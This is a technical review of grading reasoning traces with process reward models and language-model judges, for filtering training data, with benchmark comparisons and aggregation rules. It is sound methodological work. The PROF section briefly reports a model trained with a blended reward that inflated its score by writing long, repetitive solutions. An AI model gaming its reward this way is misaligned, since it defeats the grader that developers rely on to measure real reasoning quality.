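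Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested rejecting a proof if any of several judge runs objects to it. This worked steadily better with more runs, while majority voting made almost no difference. In their best version, the judge reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. On 1,000 graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

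Some of those apparent false rejects were errors in the human grading. The researchers read 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine, objected to minor faults in another nine, and made baseless objections to two. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so the rule is far safer with a strong judge.

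### One reading or one call per step

A judge can grade all the steps in one reading of the trace, or grade each step in a separate call. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* compares the two methods on ProcessBench. Each separate call includes the problem and the trace up to the step being graded. The traces average about 7.6 steps, so one call per step takes about as much compute as eight readings of the whole trace. The table gives average F1 for two of the judges.

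| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole solution | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Majority vote over eight readings | 60.9 | 76.8 |
| One call per step | 64.8 | 79.3 |
| One call per step, with voting | 73.7 | 82.0 |

Separate calls did better than voting at similar cost. The paper suggests that separate calls make the judge examine each step more thoroughly. They also avoid the risk of a long trace and the judge's notes overflowing the context window, the maximum text a model can handle at once. Grading all steps in one pass can also cause what Khalifa and colleagues call *step label interference*. Once their model had marked a step as wrong, it became more likely to mark later steps as wrong too.

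Grading steps in separate calls does not always help, though. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini grade the Hard2Verify proofs this way, with the full solution included in each call. The model raised fewer false alarms than when it read the whole proof once, but it missed more errors. It needed six rounds, or about 56 calls per proof, to find as many errors as it found in a single reading. Results were worse still when each call contained only the problem and one step, because the judge could not tell whether the step had inherited an earlier error.

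The two experiments differ in their models, problems and ways of combining runs, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. A newer reasoning model may already check every step carefully when it reads the whole proof, in which case separate calls would help less.

### Models trained to write their checks

A generative PRM writes out its checking, as a language-model judge does, but developers train it on examples with step labels, as they do with other PRMs.

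Zhao and colleagues built the training set for GenPRM from Monte Carlo labels, changed to address the main fault of hard labels. They divide the completer's success rate after a step by its rate before the step, and label the step right if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the cosine example, the success rate falls from 6 in 8 to 1 in 8 at the false identity, a ratio of 0.17, so this method correctly labels the step as wrong.

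QwQ-32B then wrote an analysis and a test program for each step, and a consensus filter removed about 51% of the solutions. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 80.5 on ProcessBench with voting over eight runs, slightly above the 78.3 scored by the Qwen team's PRM, which has ten times as many parameters.

GenPRM did not outperform QwQ-32B, the model that wrote its training examples. Zhao and colleagues report a score of 83.7 for QwQ-32B as a judge on the same test, while the previous table lists it at 74.5 for a single reading. Since two measurements of the same model can differ by nine points, ranking graders by small differences across papers is unreliable.

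ThinkPRM, from Khalifa and colleagues, needs far less data. The researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 written checks that were reasonably short and matched the human label on every step. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on these checks took 4.5 hours on one A100 GPU. The 14-billion-parameter version, whose training checks covered only about 8,000 steps, beat a plain PRM trained on about 712,000 step labels by up to 8 F1 points.

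The researchers got a clearly worse grader when they required only the final verdict to be right, rather than requiring every step label to match, even though the looser rule gave them almost twice as many checks to train on.

It is less certain that this training improves on a well-run judge. Khalifa and colleagues report large gains over the same models without training. But in *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM had a lower average F1 (63.3) than its base model without this training (68.8). They used a second model to extract the step number from each critique, which may have let them score many replies that were in the wrong format. If so, part of ThinkPRM's advantage is that it gives verdicts a program can read.

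### RefCritic and longer critiques

Tang and colleagues first trained two 14-billion-parameter models on about 10,000 critiques written by a larger one. This made their verdicts much more accurate, but their critiques were still not very useful. On problems from a 2025 competition, the verdict accuracy of the model based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. When the original model used the trained model's critiques to revise its solutions, it solved only 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% when it used its own critiques. The researchers found that many correct verdicts followed from flawed or superficial reasoning.

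They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward for a critique is

reward = J + λR

J is 1 if the critique's verdict matches whether the solution's final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. R applies only when the critique rejects a wrong solution. The original model then writes eight revised solutions, and R is the share with the right answer. The weight on R, λ, was 0 for the first 600 training steps, to avoid generating revisions, and 1 for the last 300.

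The critiques grew longer during this training, from an average of about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the version based on Qwen2.5, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the version based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was already a reasoning model. Without using any step labels, the two versions reached average F1 scores of 68.0 and 77.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 49.7 and 68.8 before the training.

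The reward has a drawback for filtering because J treats every solution with a right answer as correct, so a critic is penalised for rejecting such a solution over a bad step. The ProcessBench scores show that the critics still learned to locate errors, but training did not reward them for reporting errors that an answer check misses.

*StepWiser* (2025) instead gives the judge feedback on intermediate steps by rewarding its verdicts on individual chunks of a trace. It labels each chunk by comparing how often continuations succeed when they start before the chunk and after it. These labels share the main weakness of Monte Carlo labels.

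### Small and frontier proof checkers

Screening a large corpus with the most capable models is expensive, so it matters how much worse smaller ones are. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four open models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion.

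Each model judged proofs of Olympiad-level problems from three datasets with human grades. It received no reference solution or rubric and had to return "correct" or "incorrect". On the two datasets with marks from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The researchers used three prompts and ran each three times.

The smaller models came fairly close in accuracy. Balanced accuracy, averaged over the prompts, ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The gap in consistency was larger, as the share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three runs was up to 25 percentage points lower for the small models.

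Most of the accuracy gap between the small and frontier models came from false accepts, the worse kind of error for a filter meant to remove bad reasoning. On average, the small models' false-accept rate was 13.3 percentage points higher, while the false-reject rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues found that models commonly failed by repeating a flawed argument and approving it, or by supplying a missing justification themselves without reporting that it was missing.

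Changing the prompt affected every model. A strict prompt requiring step-by-step checking nearly eliminated false accepts for most models but made them reject many sound proofs. It lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting by about 27 points. The researchers suggest that a judge working step by step may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem. *Scaling Generative Verifiers* also found large differences between prompts. Reinforcement learning reduced these differences but mainly adjusted how strict the judge was and did little to improve its mathematical reasoning.

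Naik and colleagues next had an AI coding agent search for prompts that address the small models' failures. One prompt has the judge try to repair the proof and mark it incorrect if it needs repairs, which makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, the larger GPT-OSS model identified the right error with at least one of 12 such prompts. No single prompt found nearly as many, and the strictest found 108. GPT-5 Mini had identified the errors using reference proofs, and the researchers checked only 15 of its annotations by hand.

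These prompts reject too many sound proofs to serve as a filter on their own, so the researchers built a second set to balance the risk of rejecting sound proofs against that of accepting flawed ones. They run a general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each, and a proof passes if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it. On one dataset, the balanced accuracy of the smaller Qwen3.5 model rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the share of proofs with consistent verdicts rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

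This result depended on using varied prompts. Running the best single prompt 12 times did not match it, and merging all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeated calls with the same prompt tend to produce the same mistakes, so extra votes add little.

### Checking a proof block by block

Barkallah and colleagues change the proof rather than the prompt. They first have a language model rewrite the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. They instruct the model not to correct mistakes as it rewrites, and a further check compares every block with the original proof.

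A judge then examines each block separately. It receives the premises and the statements of any earlier results that the block uses, and assumes those results are true. Finally, another model call reviews all the objections, discards minor ones, and traces the rest back to the original text. The researchers repeat this process several times and reject a proof if any run finds an error.

The method makes hidden assumptions easier to find. One Olympiad solution proved that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but later treated this as proof of the much stronger claim that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. The rewritten proof placed the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the judge flagged the mismatch.

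In the hardest test, GPT-5.5 judged 16 proofs that AI systems had written for research-level problems. Expert referees had found 24 distinct errors in these proofs. Precision and recall are calculated per error, not per proof, against the referees' findings.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Block-by-block checking, one run | 0.77 | 0.66 |

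Block-by-block checking found about three more of the 24 errors than whole-proof reading, so the exact size of its advantage is uncertain. Additional runs raised its recall to 0.71 but barely changed that of whole-proof reading. Block-by-block checking also did better on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, although both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

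The researchers removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. On Hard2Verify, the rewritten proof helped even when the judge read it in a single pass, so some of the benefit comes from stating premises and conclusions explicitly. Without the final review of objections, the method did worse than an ordinary reading of the original proof.

Barkallah and colleagues tested only mathematical proofs. A raw reasoning trace would probably be harder to convert because it mixes the final argument with guesses and abandoned attempts. The rewriting model would have to preserve those mistakes without treating them as part of the proof.

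## How do step scores become a decision to keep or drop a trace?

When a judge labels a whole trace correct or incorrect, the filter can use that label directly. A PRM scores each step instead, so the developer has to choose how to split the trace into steps, how to combine the scores, and which combined scores are too low. These choices can determine whether a long trace is kept, even when the PRM is good.

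### One trace through the filter

Suppose the model in the cosine example had corrected its mistake, so that its trace ended with the right answer and passed an answer check. The table splits this trace into five steps and gives each a made-up score.

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| cos 568° = cos 208° | 0.96 |
| cos 208° = cos(180° − 208°) = cos 28°, from the false identity | 0.10 |
| So n = 28 | 0.20 |
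| But cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so the identity is wrong | 0.90 |
| cos 208° = −cos 28° = cos 152°, so n = 152 | 0.95 |

An aggregation rule turns the step scores r₁ to r_T into one score for the trace. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) records the four most common ones and uses the product by default. With a threshold of 0.5, they give these results:

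| Rule | Formula | Trace score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, r_T) | 0.10 | Drop |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T | 0.016 | Drop |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T | 0.62 | Keep |
| Last step | r_T | 0.95 | Keep |

Suppose a trace contains a mistake, but most of its steps are good, including the last. Filtering by the minimum or product of the step scores can drop this trace, while filtering by the mean or by the last step's score can keep it.

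### Where one step ends and the next begins

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of published work starts a new step at every blank line. This is easy to do and often works. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82% of the paragraphs in long traces contained only one kind of reasoning. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting at every sentence instead raised that share from 73% to 89%, but also raised the average number of steps from 112 to 182. If every step scores 0.98, the extra steps lower the product of the step scores from 0.10 to 0.03, although the text is the same.

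Where a model puts blank lines also depends on its writing style. When Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench, they found that some solutions had so many blank lines that the steps were incomplete fragments, while others packed several steps into one paragraph. *StepWiser* gives the example of a model that puts blank lines around its equations, which separates each equation from its explanation. *Reasoning Jury* splits only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence, so code and multi-line algebra are more likely to stay together.

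Alternatively, a language model can choose the step boundaries. Zheng and colleagues replaced all line breaks with spaces and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers removed any whose final answer changed. Reproducing a whole trace this way takes a lot of computation when it runs to 15,000 tokens. For DeltaBench, the test set of long traces in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues first split each trace at blank lines, then had GPT-4 name the first and last step of each larger "section", which gave an average of 16 sections per trace. Having fewer units to judge reduces the chances of a false alarm, but a flagged section may contain many sound lines.

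Better step boundaries do not always change the result much. Yang and colleagues used their PRM to pick one of ten solutions to each problem from a 2024 competition. The chosen solution was correct for 53% of the problems when they split the solutions at words such as "reconsider", and for 50% when they split at blank lines. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is one problem.

A trace may also be too long for the PRM. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the DeepSeek-R1 responses mentioned earlier average about 15,500. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering* removes the thinking trace and scores only the solution that follows. This is a poor fit for a distillation dataset, because the student learns mostly from the thinking trace.

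### Which rule suits which PRM

Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct, which they calculate by multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that using either the product or the minimum of the step scores makes sense when each score measures whether that step is correct, as with PRMs trained on labels from people or language-model judges.

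A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels predicts at each step whether the solution will succeed. Its scores depend heavily on one another, so multiplying them counts the same doubt many times. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last score for these PRMs because it takes in the whole solution. When they picked the best of eight solutions, the last score worked better than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and worse for the others. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) follow the same logic in *Reward Under Attack*, using the minimum for the Qwen team's PRM, which locates the first error, and the last score for Skywork's PRMs, which estimate the chance of success.

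The last step's score therefore adds little on a corpus that has already passed an answer check. Finding bad steps there requires both a PRM that scores correctness and a rule that responds to individual steps.

The mean step score barely changes when one step in a long trace is bad. If 99 steps score 0.98 and one scores 0, the mean is 0.97, compared with 0.98 if every step is good. *PRISM* has a similar weakness. It calculates the share of correct steps, counting neutral ones as half, then adjusts the result based on the judge's verdict on the final answer. An answer judged wrong keeps the score below 0.3, and one judged right guarantees at least 0.5. This works for choosing between solutions, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would largely repeat the answer check.

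In Lightman and colleagues' best-of-1,860 test, scoring solutions by their minimum step score did only 0.6 percentage points worse than using the product of the step scores. But they were comparing solutions to the same problem by the same model, whereas a corpus filter applies one threshold to traces of very different lengths.

### How errors add up over a long trace

The table shows what happens to sound traces of different lengths. The second column assumes that every step scores 0.98. The third assumes that the filter uses the minimum rule, which drops a trace if any step scores below the threshold, and that each sound step has an independent 1% chance of scoring below it.

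| Steps | Product of the scores | Sound traces dropped by the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 35 | 0.49 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 63% |

If a PRM scores every step 0.98, the product rule with a threshold of 0.5 drops every trace of 35 steps or more, even if every step is correct. PRM scores are rarely accurate enough to justify this. If each step really had a 2% chance of being wrong, only 13% of 100-step traces would be free of errors, but if the true chance of a correct step is 99.9%, 90% of them would be. An inaccuracy of about two percentage points per step therefore has little effect on the score of a five-step trace but makes the score of a 100-step trace far too low.

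The minimum does not shrink in this way, but every extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. The share of sound T-step traces dropped is 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of a false alarm on one step. To drop only 10% of sound 100-step traces, the PRM would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

In practice, false alarms are not independent. A PRM that misreads a trace's notation is likely to flag many of its steps, and Khalifa and colleagues found that one "wrong" verdict made their model more likely to give others. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 100-step traces average one false alarm each. But if each affected trace has five, only 20% of traces are affected, and if each affected trace had false alarms on all its steps, only 1% would be. Clustering therefore reduces the number of sound traces lost, but it may concentrate the losses in particular topics or writing styles.

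Longer traces are also more likely to contain a real error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the error rate per step is constant, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. At an error rate of 1% per step, 63% of 100-step traces contain at least one real error. A filter that drops more long traces than short ones is therefore not necessarily biased, and the only way to tell is to check the traces it dropped.

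### Choosing a threshold

Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for the Skywork PRMs that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. At that threshold, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 82.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 31.9% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions.

Solution length explains only part of this drop. Sound solutions averaged 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. If each step had the same independent chance of a false alarm on both benchmarks, the PRM would have accepted about 73% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the PRM estimates the chance of success, which is lower on Olympiad problems, so a threshold suited to easy problems is too high for them.

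For this reason, He and colleagues did not reuse thresholds from ProcessBench on their long traces. They set a relative cut-off,

t = μ − σ

where μ is the mean of all the section scores in the dataset and σ is their standard deviation. The cut-off adjusts automatically if a PRM gives lower scores to long traces in general. But it flags a similar share of sections however many are wrong, about 16% if the scores follow a normal distribution. With 16 sections per trace and independent flags, 94% of traces would have at least one. The cut-off can point to suspicious sections, as He and colleagues intended, but a filter could not drop every trace that contains one.

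Another option is to rank the traces by score and drop a fixed share, such as the lowest 20%. The scores then only need to put the traces in the right order. However, the filter drops 20% whether 2% or 50% of the traces are flawed. If longer traces tend to score lower, it also drops mainly the longest ones. Ranking traces only against others of similar length, or against other solutions to the same problem, reduces this length bias.

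A filter can also lower a step's score when the PRM's prediction is uncertain. Li and colleagues score each step as μ − 0.5σ, where μ is here the predicted chance of success for that step and σ is the standard deviation of that prediction. A step with μ = 0.8 gets 0.70 if σ is 0.2 and 0.78 if σ is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.75 would flag it only in the first case. They choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on labelled data.

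The most direct way to set any of these thresholds is to label a sample of the actual corpus. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering* does something similar for individual answers, testing 24 thresholds on data with known correct answers and correcting for the number tried.

### Traces that correct themselves

A filter that drops a trace at its first error would drop the imagined cosine trace at its second step, regardless of the later correction. Across a whole corpus, it would remove the examples that show a student how to recover from a mistake.

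There is some evidence that student models need examples of mistakes being corrected. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) studies a "blind spot", in which models fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning on traces that contain errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%. It also shrank on math problems, although more than 98% of the sampled training traces were not about math.

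Still, not every revision is worth keeping. Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* that over 90% of revisions in long traces either confirmed a correct answer or failed to fix a wrong one.

The PRM that Yang and colleagues trained for reflective reasoning can distinguish a recovery from a continuing mistake. Under their labelling rules, the second and third cosine steps are wrong and the fourth and fifth are right. To see whether the later labels helped, the researchers trained another PRM on the same solutions but only up to the first error. When each PRM picked the best of 64 solutions, the one trained on all the steps chose a right answer for 79.2% of problems from MATH, compared with 78.0% for the other. The gain is small, but this test doesn't measure how well the PRMs detect errors.

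Even this PRM is unsafe to use with the minimum rule. It marks about 19% of correct steps as wrong, and the MATH solutions in the study average 13 steps. If those mistakes were independent, the filter would drop 94% of fully correct solutions.

Yang and colleagues themselves use the last score. With their labels, a high last score means that the trace has returned to sound reasoning, so the rule keeps traces that recover from an error. It also keeps a trace with an uncorrected false side remark. Dropping only traces with uncorrected errors requires matching each correction to its error, and step scores don't contain that information. A judge can supply it if the prompt includes that instruction, as in SCOPE-RL.

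### Repairing a trace instead of deleting it

Cutting a trace just before its first error removes the mistake but usually also the answer. Only the first line of the cosine trace would remain. It makes more sense to cut the extra checking that many traces do after reaching the right answer. Han and colleagues rebuild solutions as an attempt, a critique and, if necessary, a revision. If the critique confirms a correct answer, they place the end-of-text marker immediately after it, which trains the student to stop there.

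*LogicTrack* (2026) edits the mistakes in its traces. It uses formal logic solvers to find a fully verified path to the answer, along with the wrong steps the model tried on the way. Some of its training traces contain only verified steps. Others contain a wrong step, then a special backtracking token, and then the verified continuation. The method keeps a wrong step only if everything before it matches the verified path, so each mistake stays short and has a clear correction.

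Masking leaves the text unchanged and excludes the bad parts from the training objective. Han and colleagues use the loss

L = −Σ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for tokens in a wrong first attempt and 1 for the rest. In the cosine trace, a developer could mask the second and third steps. The student would still see the false identity as context for the correction, but training would not reward it for writing the identity.

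Masking also makes false alarms much less harmful, though missed errors do as much harm as before. If 1% of sound steps are wrongly flagged, masking loses an average of one step from a sound 100-step trace, while the minimum rule discards 63% of such traces.

The results from Han and colleagues do not show how much masking helps by itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 39.2% after fine-tuning on the restructured traces and rose to 48.0% only after reinforcement learning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) also trains on parts of a trace but selects them by importance. In one comparison, dividing traces into an average of 33.5 segments instead of 22.5 gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs, so the choice of boundaries matters for partial training too.

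### PROF: combining step scores with answer checks

Step scores can also filter the traces that a model produces during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* introduces a method for this called PROF (Process Consistency Filter). The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and PROF selects four for training. The PRM affects which solutions PROF keeps, but the reward still depends only on the final answer.

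PROF gives each solution the score

s = (mean of the step scores − penalty) × o

where o is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty is 10 if the solution has only one step or at least 30, and 0 otherwise. PROF ranks the right-answer and wrong-answer solutions separately and drops the lowest scores in each group, which removes right answers with weak steps and wrong answers with strong ones. It also balances the groups as far as possible. If six of the eight solutions are right, it drops four of those and keeps both wrong ones.

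The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics test sets. GRPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method that PROF builds on, and here it uses a reward based only on the answer. "Blended reward" adds the mean step score to that reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |

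The blended reward did worst because the model learned to raise its mean score by writing long, repetitive solutions. Most of PROF's gain over GRPO came from the step scores. PROF also had eight solutions to choose from where GRPO used four, but dropping solutions at random, with the same balancing, did only slightly better than GRPO.

Ranking all the solutions together did worst of the PROF variants. Wrong-answer solutions often contain many good steps, so the filter removed too many of these solutions. On the 7-billion-parameter model, using the mean of the step scores gave 51.7%, the minimum 50.9% and the sum 50.6%. The paper attributes the two lower results to the minimum being sensitive to one badly scored step and the sum favoring long solutions, although the differences are small.

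PROF drops many sound solutions. In a test on 500 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found flawed reasoning in only 30.1% of the right-answer solutions that PROF had dropped. This matters little during reinforcement learning, because the model can write more solutions, but a developer filtering a fixed dataset could not replace the lost traces. The penalty also puts right-answer solutions with 30 or more steps at the bottom of their group, so PROF would need different settings for traces of a hundred paragraphs.

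## How often are the graders wrong on long traces?

No aggregation rule can fix a filter whose grader misses wrong steps or flags correct ones. Most measurements of these errors come from short solutions, on which the best graders do well. Graders did poorly in the few tests on longer traces, and even those traces are shorter than the ones in many distillation datasets.

### Short solutions: ProcessBench

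The usual test of graders is ProcessBench, the set of 3,400 solutions on which experts marked the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues collected the solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models. About 78% of the solutions have fewer than ten steps, and a large share of the first errors are in the first few steps.

By design, half of the solutions have a wrong final answer. About three-quarters of the flawed solutions are in that half, so an answer check would remove them without a grader.

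As before, F1 is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must identify the faulty step, and its accuracy on sound ones. The table gives some of the 2024 results, including both accuracies for Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets.

| Grader | Average F1, all four sets | First error located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
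| Math-Shepherd PRM | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge) | 61.2 | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (judge) | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini (judge) | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The PRM trained on PRM800K located the first error in 29.8% of all flawed Omni-MATH solutions, including those with wrong answers, and rejected about 14% of the sound ones. Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, 259 are flawed, and the PRM located the first error in about 73 of these (28%). At a false-reject rate of 14%, it would also discard about 33 of the 241 sound ones. If the filter dropped only these 106 solutions, 186 of the remaining 394 would be flawed, which would lower the flawed share from 52% to 47%.

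The real result would be somewhat better, because the 70% includes solutions that the PRM flagged at the wrong step, and a filter that drops whole traces would discard those too. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of failure separately for a grader that cannot see later steps. The grader located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged a different step in 37.6%, and missed the error altogether in 13.2%. Most of its failures would therefore be harmless in a filter that drops whole traces, but harmful in one that cuts or masks individual steps. Letting the grader read the later steps reduced wrong locations to 15.7%, largely because it stopped penalising detours that the rest of the solution justified.

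Graders with similar average F1 can also differ in ways that matter to a filter. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have nearly the same average, but on Omni-MATH GPT-4o rejected 34% of the sound solutions and the Qwen model rejected 9%. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had a much higher average F1 than either.

The scores for the open judges come from a majority vote over eight runs. Voting greatly improved the score of QwQ-32B-Preview, whose average F1 in a single run was 49.1. On OlympiadBench, it accepted 32% of sound solutions in a single run and 55% with voting. A developer who runs such a judge once per trace should not expect the published score.

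### Later results on short solutions

Two years later, specialised graders have improved a lot, but not all of them match o1-mini. The 14-billion-parameter version of GPRM, a generative PRM that reads the whole solution and its own earlier verdicts, reached an average F1 of 75.8. On Omni-MATH it located the first error in 72.5% of flawed solutions, close to o1-mini's figure, but it rejected 21.7% of the error-free ones, compared with 8.3% for o1-mini.

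Small general models vary widely in how well they grade. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models without their "thinking" mode. With the standard prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an average F1 of 65.9 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.9. The smaller model scored low because it approved almost everything, and it located only 8.0% of the first errors on Omni-MATH.

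Graders make mistakes even on grade-school math problems. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V3.2, reading each GSM8K solution in one pass, found the first error in 80.7% of the flawed solutions and accepted 79.3% of the sound ones. When it checked solutions in smaller blocks, it accepted 95.3% of the sound ones but found the first error about as often as before.

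*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a verifier that converts a trace into a structured form before checking each step. Its GSM8K results score only whether the verifier accepts the whole solution, which is the result a filter uses. The verifier wrongly accepted 20 of 207 flawed solutions (9.7%) and wrongly rejected 22 of 193 sound ones (11.4%).

Published scores for the strongest recent models are scarce. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) tabulates results on these benchmarks but gives scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on Hard2Verify, a harder set of proofs. o1-mini already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench in 2024, so that benchmark probably has little room left to separate the best current judges.

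### Long traces: DeltaBench

He et al. built DeltaBench to test graders on the output of reasoning models. It has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are about mathematics, 373 about programming, 154 about physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 about general reasoning.

The traces average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, each covering one subtask. They are much longer than ProcessBench solutions, but even the longest, at 13,246 tokens, is shorter than the average of about 15,500 for the DeepSeek-R1 responses described at the start.

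For DeltaBench, annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked each section of a trace for correctness and usefulness, at about $15 per trace. They worked on traces that automatic checks of the final result had flagged as likely to contain errors. DeltaBench can therefore be used to measure how many bad sections a grader finds, but it is little help in estimating how many fully sound traces the grader would reject.

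The researchers asked judges to list every faulty section, and they applied the relative cut-off described earlier to the PRMs' scores. They measured precision and recall over sections rather than traces. They calculated F1, the harmonic mean of the two, for each trace and then averaged it across traces.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (judge) | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
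| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion parameters | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 22.9% | 22.9% | 19.9 |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion parameters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2 |

The best judge missed more than four in ten faulty sections, and the best PRM missed seven in ten. Nearly two-thirds of each grader's flags were false alarms.

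A filter that drops whole traces needs to find only one error in each. GPT-4-turbo correctly identified at least one error in 69% of the traces and the first error in 57%. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 were 41% and 30%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current judges would very likely do better.

o1-mini's position is surprising, given its large lead on ProcessBench. He et al. examined the failures of several weak judges and found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview often did not follow the instructions. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to answer the question themselves instead of checking the trace, and o1-preview sometimes assumed the trace was correct without examining it thoroughly. Some of the low scores therefore reflect how the models handled the task as much as their ability to recognise an error.

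The PRMs' results depend heavily on the cut-off. The section that the Skywork PRM scored lowest was faulty in about 32% of traces, so its scores contain some information even though it appears useless in the table. The figure for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM was 49%. When the researchers set the cut-off at a fixed quantile of the scores instead, this PRM's recall rose to 73.9% and its F1 to 46.5, higher than the best judge's.

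He et al. think this second method makes the PRMs look better than they are, because it forces them to mark a fixed proportion of sections as wrong. But their main cut-off has a similar weakness. It is safer to conclude that the ranking of PRMs and judges on long traces depends on the threshold, which a developer would have to tune anyway.

Graders were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors, such as choosing an unsuitable method. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. Recognising a poor choice of method requires understanding the problem, while redoing a sum requires reading little else.

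### Why the two sets of scores cannot be compared

The best ProcessBench score in 2024, 87.9, and the score of 40.8 on DeltaBench measure different things, so the gap between them can't simply be attributed to length.

A grader that flagged every step of every trace would have an F1 of zero on ProcessBench, because it would accept no sound solutions. On a DeltaBench trace with 4 wrong sections out of 16, a made-up but plausible number, it would have 100% recall and 25% precision. Its F1 would be 40, close to the best judge's, even though it can't tell wrong sections from correct ones.

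The tasks differ too. Graders have to find only the first error in ProcessBench, which covers only mathematics, but all the errors in DeltaBench, which also includes code and science. A DeltaBench trace may also contain an abandoned mistake followed by a new attempt, so the grader has to work out which parts still count.

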